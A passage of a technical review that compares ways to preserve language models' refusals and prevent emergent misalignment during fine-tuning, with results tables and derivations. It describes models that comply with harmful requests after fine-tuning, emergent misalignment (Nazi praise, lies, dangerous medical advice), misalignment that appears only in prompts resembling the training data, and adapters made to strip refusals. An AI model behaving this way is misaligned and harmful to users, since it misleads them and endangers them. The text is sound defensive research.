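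Distillation's success is more surprising, because it never used a harmful prompt. Shi and colleagues found that a KL penalty on the new task's own answers did little to protect other skills. Distillation also had the lowest maths score, so it may have worked partly by restraining learning in general.

### MagMax is not interpolation toward the parent

Alssum and colleagues conclude from MagMax's results that selecting or interpolating weights after training may not balance safety and skill well. But they tested only selection, since MagMax keeps the larger of two changes for each weight.

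Suppose a weight was 0 before safety training and 0.3 after it. If fine-tuning then lowers it to 0.1, MagMax keeps the parent's 0.3. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, MagMax keeps 0.5, and if fine-tuning takes it to −0.4, MagMax keeps −0.4. Interpolation at α = 0.5 would give 0.2, 0.4 and −0.05 in these three cases. MagMax completely undoes some fine-tuning changes and leaves others untouched, including some that reversed the safety training.

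If MagMax's scaling factor is below 1, the method also moves the model toward the version without safety training, whereas interpolation moves it toward the aligned parent. The 16.0% attack success rate is therefore poor evidence about what interpolation would achieve.

### When the customer's data include harmful examples

Harmful examples in the customer's data train the model to comply where the parent would refuse. (Narrow training on bad examples can also make a model misbehave much more broadly, which is a separate problem.) Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the maths data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the maths score.

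| Harmful share of the data | No anchor | Hidden-state distillation | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7 / 22.4 | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.3 / 20.8 |
| 20% | 83.3 / 22.0 | 55.6 / 18.2 | 3.5 / 20.0 |
| 30% | 84.8 / 21.4 | 59.9 / 19.6 | 4.8 / 20.6 |

DER preserved refusals far better than distillation did. Its penalty applies to stored safety examples that the customer can't change, while the distillation penalty applies to the fine-tuning examples that train the model to comply.

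Distillation's sudden collapse between 10% and 20% harmful data may not be real. On all three tasks, its reported attack success rate at 10% is identical to the rate with clean data, to one decimal place. Such a match is unlikely by chance, so one set of figures may have been copied into the other table by mistake. If so, distillation might already have been failing at 10%. The results at 20% and 30% would not be affected.

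A-GEM was also less reliable with harmful data. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the attack success rate after maths training was 16.6%, compared with 0.9% on clean data. A-GEM blocks conflicting updates but doesn't pull the model back once it has drifted.

DER needed very little stored data. With 10% harmful data, cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5% and left the maths score about the same.

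DER's main drawback was that it refused harmless requests. After maths training with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of prompts in three sets that look dangerous but aren't, compared with 1.3% for the unanchored model and 3.0% for the distilled one. Alssum and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the extra safety data, but their comparison has no figure for the aligned parent. The parent may have refused about as many, in which case DER only preserved its refusal rate.

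### Matching the parent or training on refusals

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) helps to settle this because it includes measurements of the parents too. It also separates two kinds of replay. When replaying a harmful prompt, a trainer can train the model to write a refusal or to match the parent's logits on the same text, as DER does. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested all four combinations of these two losses, with each one on or off.

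They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both already instruction-tuned, on code, German news summaries and science questions in turn. The store held 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts that resembled them, with helpful answers. The table shows averages over three orderings of the tasks. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests refused in the XSTest and the harder OR-Bench-hard tests.

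| Model | Method | Attack success rate | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Parent | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | No anchor | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Training on refusals | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Matching logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | Parent | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | No anchor | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Training on refusals | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
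| | Matching logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Matching logits kept each model close to its parent, faults included. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Training on refusals made both models much safer than their parents, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

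The two losses explain the difference. The logit penalty is zero at the parent, so it can hold the model there but can't improve on it. Training on written refusals still has a gradient at the parent, because the parent doesn't give those exact answers a probability of 1. That gradient keeps making refusals more likely, even if the parent already refuses the stored prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had chosen only harmful prompts that the parent refused. Logit matching preserved those refusals without extending them to the many requests that Mistral accepted.

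DER's very low attack success rate in the LLaMA2 experiment therefore presumably depended on a parent that seldom complied with harmful requests. A company with such a parent can train its model to match the parent's logits. With a parent like Mistral, the company needs refusal examples, and probably a larger share of harmless examples too. In two task orders with both losses, an even split between harmful and harmless examples cut OR-Bench-hard refusals from about 62% to 49%, while attack success rose from 7.5% to about 11%.

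The methods' scores on the new task hardly differ. For instance, Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever loss was used. A customer who checked only the new skill would not notice that one version refused five times as many difficult harmless requests as the parent.

Task order also mattered. Without an anchor, training on science questions raised Llama's attack success rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A test after one round of customisation can therefore miss damage that appears after several.

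### Penalties without safety examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, got much weaker results from anchoring. They fine-tuned three chat models on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. Their own method leaves out training examples with unusually large gradients instead of using an anchor. These examples are mostly questions with very short answers, whereas the model would normally write longer ones.

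The first three numeric columns are attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, averaged over the stages of training. The last column is for HarmBench, a more varied set.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 31.0% |
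| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference. EWC halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 with no loss in average task score (59.5%, against 59.1% without an anchor), which is a better result than the paper suggests when it calls EWC insufficient. EWC also lowered Llama's attack success rate by 4 points on AdvBench, so the paper's description of it as worsening Llama's safety is true only on HarmBench.

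These results are consistent with DER's success, because the penalties used no safety examples. Bach and colleagues wanted a method that needs none. If their KL penalty applied to the task data, as is usual, it constrained the model's answers about medicine and arithmetic but left its answers to harmful requests free to change. EWC had a similar weakness if its importance scores came from the earlier tasks, whereas Alssum and colleagues estimated importance on safety data.

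The parent models and the training also differed. Bach and colleagues first trained on general instructions, partly to make the models refuse less, so some of what they count as lost safety was intended. They also averaged over four stages, while Alssum and colleagues tested after a single task. The paper's main comparison gives only one result per penalty, so a stronger KL penalty might have helped.

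Selecting moderate-gradient examples did better than either penalty on all three models. Part of the benefit came from using less data, since random selection also lowered the rate on every model. Selecting by gradient lowered it further but increased computation by 51%. A company could select from the customer's data this way and also add its own data for replay.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a penalty on weights alone or on activations alone can't preserve safety. For a layer with weights $W$ and input $h$, they write the change in $Wh$ as approximately

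$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

so a small $\Delta W$ still leaves the first term free. This is a good objection to constraining only some layers. It is weaker against L2-SP on the whole network, because on a fixed prompt a layer's input can change only if the weights of earlier layers change. The argument against penalising activations alone is stronger, since matching activations on one set of harmful prompts leaves the model free to change on others. Their method limits both. It removes the part of each weight update that would alter a layer's output on known harmful prompts, and it penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal.

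### Interpolation or a safety vector

If someone has only a finished model but can also get its aligned parent, plain interpolation is the obvious thing to try. Another option, used by RESTA (2024), is to add a safety vector to the finished model's weights, such as the difference between an aligned model and an unaligned version of it.

A simple calculation shows how the two differ. Let $b$ be the model before safety training and $v$ the change that safety training made, so that the parent is $b + v$. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new skill $u$ and undoes a share $c$ of the safety training. The derivative is then $b + (1-c)v + u$. Interpolating it with the parent gives

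$$b + (1-\alpha c)\,v + \alpha u$$

while adding $s$ times the safety vector gives

$$b + (1-c+s)\,v + u$$

If fine-tuning undid 60% of the safety training, interpolation at α = 0.5 brings it back to 70% but halves the change that produced the new skill. Adding 0.6 of the safety vector restores all of the safety training without weakening the new skill. But adding too much takes the model beyond the parent and could make it refuse harmless requests. Interpolation can't overshoot like this, and it requires only the parent, while the safety vector also requires an unaligned model.

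The calculation assumes that fine-tuning weakens refusals by reversing the change that created them. It also treats safety as proportional to the share of $v$ that remains, which may understate how well interpolation works. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier evidence of a "safety basin" around aligned models, a region of weights where attack success stays low before rising abruptly at the edge. If the line from the derivative to the parent crosses such an edge, a modest reduction in α could restore most refusals, so closely spaced values of α are worth testing.

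Nobody seems to have settled this by experiment. The refusal papers discussed here include many elaborate repairs in their main comparisons, but not plain interpolation toward the aligned parent.

Some of those repairs closely resemble interpolation. Safe LoRA compares the aligned model with its pre-trained version to find the directions in which safety training changed the weights, then projects the fine-tuning update onto them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to models they had already fine-tuned without anchoring. On Llama, attack success fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, and refusals on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. They count the extra refusals as a drawback, but the parent refused 72.4%, so the projection partly restored the parent's behaviour on both measures. On Mistral, the same setting slightly raised attack success. In a separate test with one task order, projecting every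 update lowered it from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the parent's rate.

SafeMERGE (2025) merges a fine-tuned LoRA with a safety-tuned one, which must be trained first, in selected layers only. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested SafeMERGE on five medical, legal and financial models. It raised refusals of ordinary, harmless instructions by 11 to 19 percentage points, a serious drawback for a model meant for everyday work.

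### Amplifying the parent's refusal signal

Chhabra and colleagues propose a more targeted edit called SPECTRA. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned parent and take the difference between its average internal activations on the two. This gives a refusal direction $r$. They then run harmful prompts through the derivative to find the main directions in which one layer's output varies, and write $\Pi$ for the projection onto those directions. The edit changes that layer's weights from $W$ to

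$$W' = W + s\,r r^\top \Pi W$$

If the layer's old output was $h = Wx$, the new output is $h + s\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r$. The edit therefore amplifies a refusal signal that is already present. An output with no such signal stays the same, so most harmless prompts should be unaffected. For the same reason, SPECTRA can't restore refusals if fine-tuning has removed the signal completely.

Using the parent's direction made a large difference. On a medical derivative of Llama-2, an automated attack succeeded 31% of the time. Strengthening the derivative's own refusal direction in the same layer lowered this to 25%, and strengthening the parent's lowered it to 4%. (This test edited the full weight matrices, without the projection.)

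The full SPECTRA method worked best on a financial derivative of Gemma-2, where the attack success rate fell from 21% to 0% on direct harmful requests and from 72% to 7% on harmful financial requests. For the financial derivative of Llama-2, the rate on financial requests fell only from 8.5% to 7.0%, and the success rate of the same automated attack fell from 62% to 47%. All three Llama-2 derivatives already refused every direct request in the general test, so SPECTRA mainly improved their resistance to attacks and to harmful requests in their own field.

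False refusals rose by at most 1.3 points. But the test used ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which a model has little reason to refuse, so this doesn't show that SPECTRA avoids the problem that replay had on borderline requests. The researchers also tuned the strength and rank separately for each model, and a user would have to do the same.

A single direction may not account for refusals in every model. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction from a Llama model trained on refusals, it lost only 6% of its refusals, while a model anchored to the parent's logits lost 71%. Keeping the direction intact didn't guarantee safety, since the Mistral model anchored to its parent's logits kept it almost unchanged and still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests.

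### Repairing a downloaded adapter

Many public derivatives are LoRA adapters, which a user adds to a base model. Some are made for base models that never had safety training, so interpolating toward the parent can't restore refusals. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026), adapters trained with a KL penalty toward the unaligned base had an attack success rate of 71.2%, compared with 71.4% without the penalty. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered it to 2.0%.

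Their repair method, NeWTral, is meant to predict what a finished adapter would have looked like if its maker had included safety examples. They trained pairs of adapters on the same subject, one with safety data and one without, then trained a network to turn the weights of the unsafe adapter into those of the safe one.

They found that two kinds of network failed in opposite ways. One made small corrections that preserved the adapter's knowledge but left it less safe. The other made large corrections that gave adapters for different subjects nearly the same weights, which destroyed much of their expertise. NeWTral mixes the two outputs, with a separate coefficient for each LoRA matrix:

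$$W_{\text{repaired}} = (1-g)\,W_{\text{small}} + g\,W_{\text{large}}$$

A third network sets $g$ from simple statistics of the matrix. This is interpolation between two proposed repairs, and neither is the parent.

On seven base models, NeWTral lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% for held-out adapters from the researchers' own training process. Of 14 public adapters, 12 improved, but the overall share of harmful, coherent answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%. The best result was a fall from 63% to 16%, for an adapter trained to give risky financial advice. In the two that didn't improve, a large part of the adapter had a shape that the network couldn't process.

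The public test is also less realistic than it looks from the count of 12 adapters. Five of them were made to remove refusals from aligned models, but the researchers attached them to unaligned models, which had no refusals to remove. The paper's own test also confirms that NeWTral doesn't protect against a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it.

Arazzi and colleagues argue that no fixed safety vector can repair every adapter. The changes that made unsafe adapters safe pointed in almost unrelated directions for different subjects, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. This would be a problem for methods like RESTA and Safe LoRA. However, two training runs on the same subject would also differ by chance, and the paper's main analysis doesn't compare such runs. The low similarity may therefore overstate how much the required correction depends on the subject.

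### Leaving the weights alone

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trade-off in the weights by leaving them unchanged. It attaches a small network that uses the derivative's internal activations to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The system refuses prompts classified as harmful, and the derivative answers the rest as usual. A second network, trained on 18 other derivatives of the same parent, generates this classifier from the derivative's activations on 50 prompts.

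On 12 derivatives of each of two parents, average harmful response rates fell to 0.1% or less, from 19% to 31% depending on the test and the parent. For comparison, Aliev and colleagues also used OneShot, which retrains the finished models on a single safety example. OneShot also made them much safer, but one Llama derivative's accuracy on science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%.

The table compares what each repair requires and how much it reduces task skill. The scores come from different tests, so only the two rows from the HyperSafe paper are directly comparable.

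| Method | What someone must supply | Change in task score, points |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | The aligned parent, harmful and harmless prompts, and tuning for each model | −2.2 to +3.3 |
| NeWTral | Nothing from the user, but a publisher must train on paired adapters for each base model | −3.7 on average |
| HyperSafe | 50 prompts from the user, and a generator trained on other derivatives of the same parent | −0.8 for Llama-3, −0.2 for Qwen2 |
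| OneShot | One safety example and further training | −15.3 for Llama-3, −6.4 for Qwen2 |

HyperSafe has the best figures, but its main tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, which are the ones a prompt classifier is most likely to block by mistake. It is also better suited to a company that hosts the model than to one that publishes the weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the classifier out.

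## Emergent misalignment: what anchoring prevents and what it costs

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated settings. This is more surprising than a model learning to comply with harmful requests because it was trained on compliant answers to them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, from 2025. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code.

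Emergent misalignment tests an anchor differently from ordinary forgetting. Training on school maths problems doesn't push a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so an anchor on refusals conflicts little with the new-task loss. Training on bad medical advice pushes the model directly toward harmful answers, which the anchor has to allow on medical questions and prevent everywhere else.

Researchers therefore measure both general misalignment, on unrelated questions, and in-domain misalignment, on questions like those in the training data. In-domain misalignment counts as the new skill. Few customers would want it, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes one use, a model that writes wrong medical advice for testing medical students. Measuring in-domain misalignment also shows how well a model can learn something its parent was trained to avoid.

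### Defences during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could add to a fine-tuning service. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets, one of code with hidden vulnerabilities and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

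Two of the tested methods, a KL penalty and LDIFS, anchor the model on the fine-tuning examples themselves. LDIFS is a distillation anchor on the internal features at every fifth layer. Interleaving, a form of replay, adds ordinary instructions with harmless answers. The other two methods, preventive steering and inoculation prompting, are not anchors. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training so that the weights don't have to learn it. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, then drops this instruction after training.

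The table gives percentages for the 7B model, averaged over the four datasets. Both interleaving rows use 5% extra data.

| Method | General misalignment | In-domain misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
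| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed about 92% of general misalignment (about 95% according to the paper's discussion), but also nearly half of the in-domain behaviour. Selected interleaving removed 95% of general misalignment and left the in-domain behaviour intact, and Kaczér and colleagues judge it the best defence overall. However, it produced ten times as many incoherent answers as the KL penalty, though fewer than training with no defence.

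LDIFS probably didn't get a fair test. It had little effect on either general or in-domain misalignment at five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain anything. A similar anchor, Alssum and colleagues' hidden-state distillation, did preserve refusals.

### What the KL penalty costs

The next table gives trade-off curves for the KL penalty and selected interleaving. The KL figures at β = 0.1 differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two results for legal advice.

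| Setting | General misalignment | In-domain misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| KL, β = 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| KL, β = 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| Selected interleaving, 1% | 9.6 | 35.8 |
| Selected interleaving, 5% | 1.0 | 36.3 |
| Selected interleaving, 20% | 0.5 | 35.3 |
| Selected interleaving, 50% | 0.2 | 36.1 |

The KL penalty has a real trade-off here and interleaving has almost none, probably because they act on different prompts. The penalty compares the model with its parent on the bad examples, so it restrains the narrow behaviour directly and the broad behaviour only as a consequence. Interleaving acts on other prompts and leaves the model free to learn the bad examples.

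Insecure code is an exception to the averages. A penalty of β = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely affected the in-domain rate (50.2%, against 51.6% with no defence). No penalty strength did both for the three kinds of advice.

The KL penalty can also keep a model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which a plus sign, for example, might mean multiplication. On the three versions with swapped operators, ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% to 38% and selected interleaving 33% to 38%. The model trained with the KL penalty scored 0% or 1%, the same as its parent. When the operators kept their usual meanings, it scored 48%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning.

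A simple calculation suggests that the penalty shouldn't have blocked learning altogether. Suppose the parent gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million, and let $p$ be the fine-tuned model's probability. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the loss at β = 0.1 is

$$-\log p + 0.1\left[p\log\frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}\right]$$

This is lowest at $p \approx 0.69$, or at about 0.91 if the KL divergence is taken in the other direction. In both cases, the new answer is more likely than not at the optimum. An answer with many such tokens would often be wrong, but a complete failure suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum, or that the penalty was stronger than β = 0.1 implies, perhaps because of how the code averages it over tokens. A weaker penalty might have worked, but the main comparison includes only one strength.

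A low starting score doesn't by itself make a task hard to learn under the KL penalty. On FoQA, a reading test in Faroese, the parent scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6% and the KL penalty 44.6%. FoQA answers are phrases from a given passage, so the parent may have failed mainly because it didn't give the exact phrase. OpSwap, by contrast, requires answers that contradict rules the parent already applies with confidence.

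In reinforcement learning on school maths, stronger penalties reduced the improvement from training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty. It reached 88% with β = 0.1 and 78% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61% with β = 1. Interleaving 5% of ordinary instructions gave 91%. Preventive steering left the score at 66% at one of the two strengths tested and lowered it to 38% at the other.

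### Which examples to interleave

Kaczér and colleagues select examples by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones. For an instruction and its answer $d$, the score is

$$s_d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token and ε is a small constant that stops answers with unusually low loss from dominating. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model is much less likely to give. The misaligned models never train on the dataset under test, so the company doesn't need to know in advance what a customer will upload.

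Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers removed them. Selection mattered more as the amount of data grew. With 20% random examples, 30% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 13% when the examples were selected. By the paper's estimate, scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, while a hundred fine-tuning runs take 80 GPU-hours.

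The case for selected data is weaker on the larger model. The researchers also tried interleaving the parent's own answers to randomly chosen prompts. The table compares this method with the others on Qwen2.5-32B, again with 5% extra data.

| Method | General misalignment | In-domain misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.3 | 44.4 | 7.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
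| Selected examples | 4.5 | 40.7 | 7.7 |
| Parent's own answers | 5.1 | 42.9 | 1.8 |

Training on the parent's answers gave nearly the same protection with far fewer incoherent answers, and selecting the data doesn't require misaligned models. Marek and colleagues showed that training on text sampled from the parent is also a noisy form of KL penalty. The result therefore favours anchoring on general prompts over anchoring on the bad examples, but it does not show that data works better than penalties. All figures for both Qwen2.5 models come from single runs, so the small differences may be noise.

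Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, compared mixing in two other kinds of data, ordinary instructions and self-reports (a model's answers to questions about itself). They first trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular aesthetic preferences, which raised its average score on four misalignment tests from 0.03 to 0.49. They then repeated the training with one of the two kinds making up 1% to 33% of the data. Self-reports reduced misalignment more than ordinary instructions or inoculation prompting did, and combining self-reports with inoculation prompting reduced it most.

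In the combined runs, though, the model also learned fewer of the unpopular preferences, so part of the benefit may come from learning less. Self-reports also worked less well for insecure code. After training on that code, GPT-4.1 still described itself much as before. It also matters a great deal which model writes the self-reports. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from the misaligned version, it became slightly more misaligned than the version trained on the original bad data.

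### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Mixing in harmless data may confine misalignment to certain settings instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. With that instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture.

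This is a serious concern for interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues asked their general questions in three formats but reported averages, which could hide a problem in one format. A KL penalty acts on the bad examples themselves, so it might leave less misalignment in settings that resemble them, but neither paper tests whether it does.

Training GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, lowered its rate under the coding instruction to 0.41%. Claims that a handful of good examples can repair a model deserve more caution, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this rapid recovery came largely from differences in response length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers matched the lengths, further bad examples could make the model misaligned again.

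### Anchoring a few features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, anchor only the internal features that appear to cause the broad misbehaviour. They compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version made misaligned by bad financial advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They keep features that make the parent misaligned when strengthened and make the misaligned model behave better when reversed. This leaves 20. For features that rise with misalignment, the training penalty is

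$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k(\theta)-z_k(\theta_0)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$. For features that fall with misalignment, the two terms swap places. Unlike LDIFS, the penalty ignores every other feature and any movement in the safe direction.

On average across six kinds of bad training data, the method reduced general misalignment by 93%. In-domain performance fell by 4% in relative terms, and the rate of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Its trade-off curve was better than a KL penalty's across the strengths tested. The features came only from financial advice data but also worked for health, legal, career and other data, so a company could reuse them for new customers.

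When training continued for several epochs, the misalignment gradually returned, apparently through other features in the same layer. Adding those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower, but it could still return through features outside the fixed list.

### Stopping before the damage

Early stopping also keeps a model near its parent. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints while training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Misalignment appeared in seven runs across five open models. The safe checkpoints from these runs had learned 93% of the task on average, and five of the seven had learned at least 90%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, training could stop safely at step 8 of 40 in both runs. A checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment may still be slightly misaligned, so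 these figures are somewhat optimistic.

For reckless medical advice, early stopping never avoided general misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. On average, misalignment appeared when the model had learned only 39% of the task. The KL penalty likewise separated narrow from broad behaviour well for code but poorly for advice. Medical advice is closer than code to the general test questions, many of which concern harm and safety, so it is harder to restrain the model's behaviour on one without restraining it on the other.

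### Scaling down a misaligned model

The nearest published experiment to interpolating a misaligned model toward its parent is by Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They started with LoRA adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice and mixed in a second, unrelated adapter:

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{misaligned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

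Plain interpolation would set the second term to zero. The table shows what percentage of each behaviour's original rate remained, apparently for the medical adapters.

| α | Qwen2.5-14B, broad | Qwen2.5-14B, narrow | Llama-3.1-8B, broad | Llama-3.1-8B, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85 | 85 | 63 | 82 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 70 | 44 | 69 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 50 | 16 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 28 | 7 | 12 |

Broad misalignment fell faster than the narrow behaviour. In the main test, which covered four adapters at seven values of α, the difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases and never significant in the opposite direction. At α = 0.5, both had almost disappeared.

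Zhou and Rodolà attribute this to the narrow behaviour being stored more redundantly. When they deleted random entries from an adapter's weight change, the narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues' memory model suggests another reason. Training has the strongest effect on questions like the training examples, so it may move medical answers well past the point where they turn bad, and general answers only just past it. Shrinking the weight change would then restore the general answers first.

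This is useful if the narrow behaviour is what the developer wants. Otherwise it creates a false sense of safety, because a diluted model can pass a general test and still give harmful medical advice. Dilution also fails if both adapters are misaligned. Mixtures of the medical and financial adapters kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment expected from their parents.

The results look worse than those for anchoring. On medical advice, Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty kept 69% of the narrow behaviour and 8% of the broad misalignment, and selected interleaving kept all of the narrow behaviour and 7% of the broad misalignment. The diluted Qwen model kept 70% of its narrow behaviour and 55% of its broad misalignment. But the models and training runs differ, and the second adapter also changes the model in ways that could damage the narrow skill. Zhou and Rodolà mention that shrinking an adapter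 with nothing mixed in gave results in the same direction, but they give no figures.

Another reason to expect less from interpolation is an earlier finding, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, that a model needs a smaller weight change to become broadly misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain. Training without an anchor therefore tends to find the broad solution, which interpolation can only scale down. A penalty on outputs can steer training toward a different solution. L2-SP might even favour the broad one, since it penalises larger weight changes, but none of these studies tests it.

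None of them compares plain interpolation with a KL penalty at equal task learning, either. The experiment would take few resources, because Kaczér and colleagues have released their code and researchers could use one of their unanchored models for every value of α. Steps of 0.05 would be sensible between α = 0.9 and 0.6, where most of the change in Zhou and Rodolà's test occurred. The KL runs would need more penalty strengths between β = 0.03 and 0.1, where most of the trade-off occurs. Researchers could then compare general misalignment and coherence at settings that keep, say, 90%, 70% and 50% of the in-domain behaviour, over several training runs.

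They should include one KL penalty on the bad examples and another on the parent's answers to general prompts, since these may behave very differently. They should also repeat the general questions in the style of the training data, to catch misalignment that ordinary prompts miss. OpSwap would be a good harmless task to add. An unanchored model can learn it, so interpolation would at least start from a model with the skill, and the test would measure how much of the skill remains at the α needed to make a misaligned model safe.

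## Doing both: averaging or anchoring in training, then interpolating

A trainer who controls the fine-tuning run can anchor the model during training and then interpolate it toward the parent, or build the averaging into the training itself. The two-direction quadratic example gives a first idea of how much one remedy should add to the other.

If L2-SP at strength λ trains the model and interpolation follows, the model ends at

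$$x_i = \alpha\,\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}\,d_i$$

Setting λ = 0 gives plain interpolation, and setting α = 1 gives plain L2-SP. The table also includes a combination that uses half the penalty and then interpolates mildly. As before, the new task's curvatures are (9, 1) and every method reaches a new-task loss of 0.17.

| Rise in the parent's loss | Parent curvatures (1, 9) | (5, 5) | (7.5, 2.5) | (9, 1) |
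|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α ≈ 0.816 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 1.53 | 2.65 | 3.35 | 3.77 |
| λ = 0.5, then α ≈ 0.905 | 2.01 | 2.75 | 3.21 | 3.49 |

The combination mostly falls between the other two. It beats both only at (7.5, 2.5), and by less than 4%. At that point, the old task's curvatures are uneven in the same direction as the new task's, but less so. If a combination does much better than that in an experiment, the cause is probably something this example leaves out, such as noise, repeated merges or a badly chosen α.

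### Elastic Reset

The first methods to combine averaging with training in this way came from reinforcement learning on a reward model, where the usual anchor is a KL penalty toward the frozen parent. Elastic Reset, from 2023, keeps a moving average of the model's weights during training. At regular intervals, it resets the model to the moving average, then resets the moving average to the parent and resumes training.

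The average still contains a share of the parent, so each reset pulls the model back toward the parent. Suppose the model moves one unit away from the parent at every step, the averaging rate is η = 0.01 and a reset comes every 100 steps. After 100 steps, the average is only 37 units from the parent, and the reset moves the model there. The second reset leaves the model 61 units away and the third 76, whereas without resets it would have moved 300 units in those 300 steps. Because every cycle mixes the parent in again, a reset never leaves the model more than about 102 units away.

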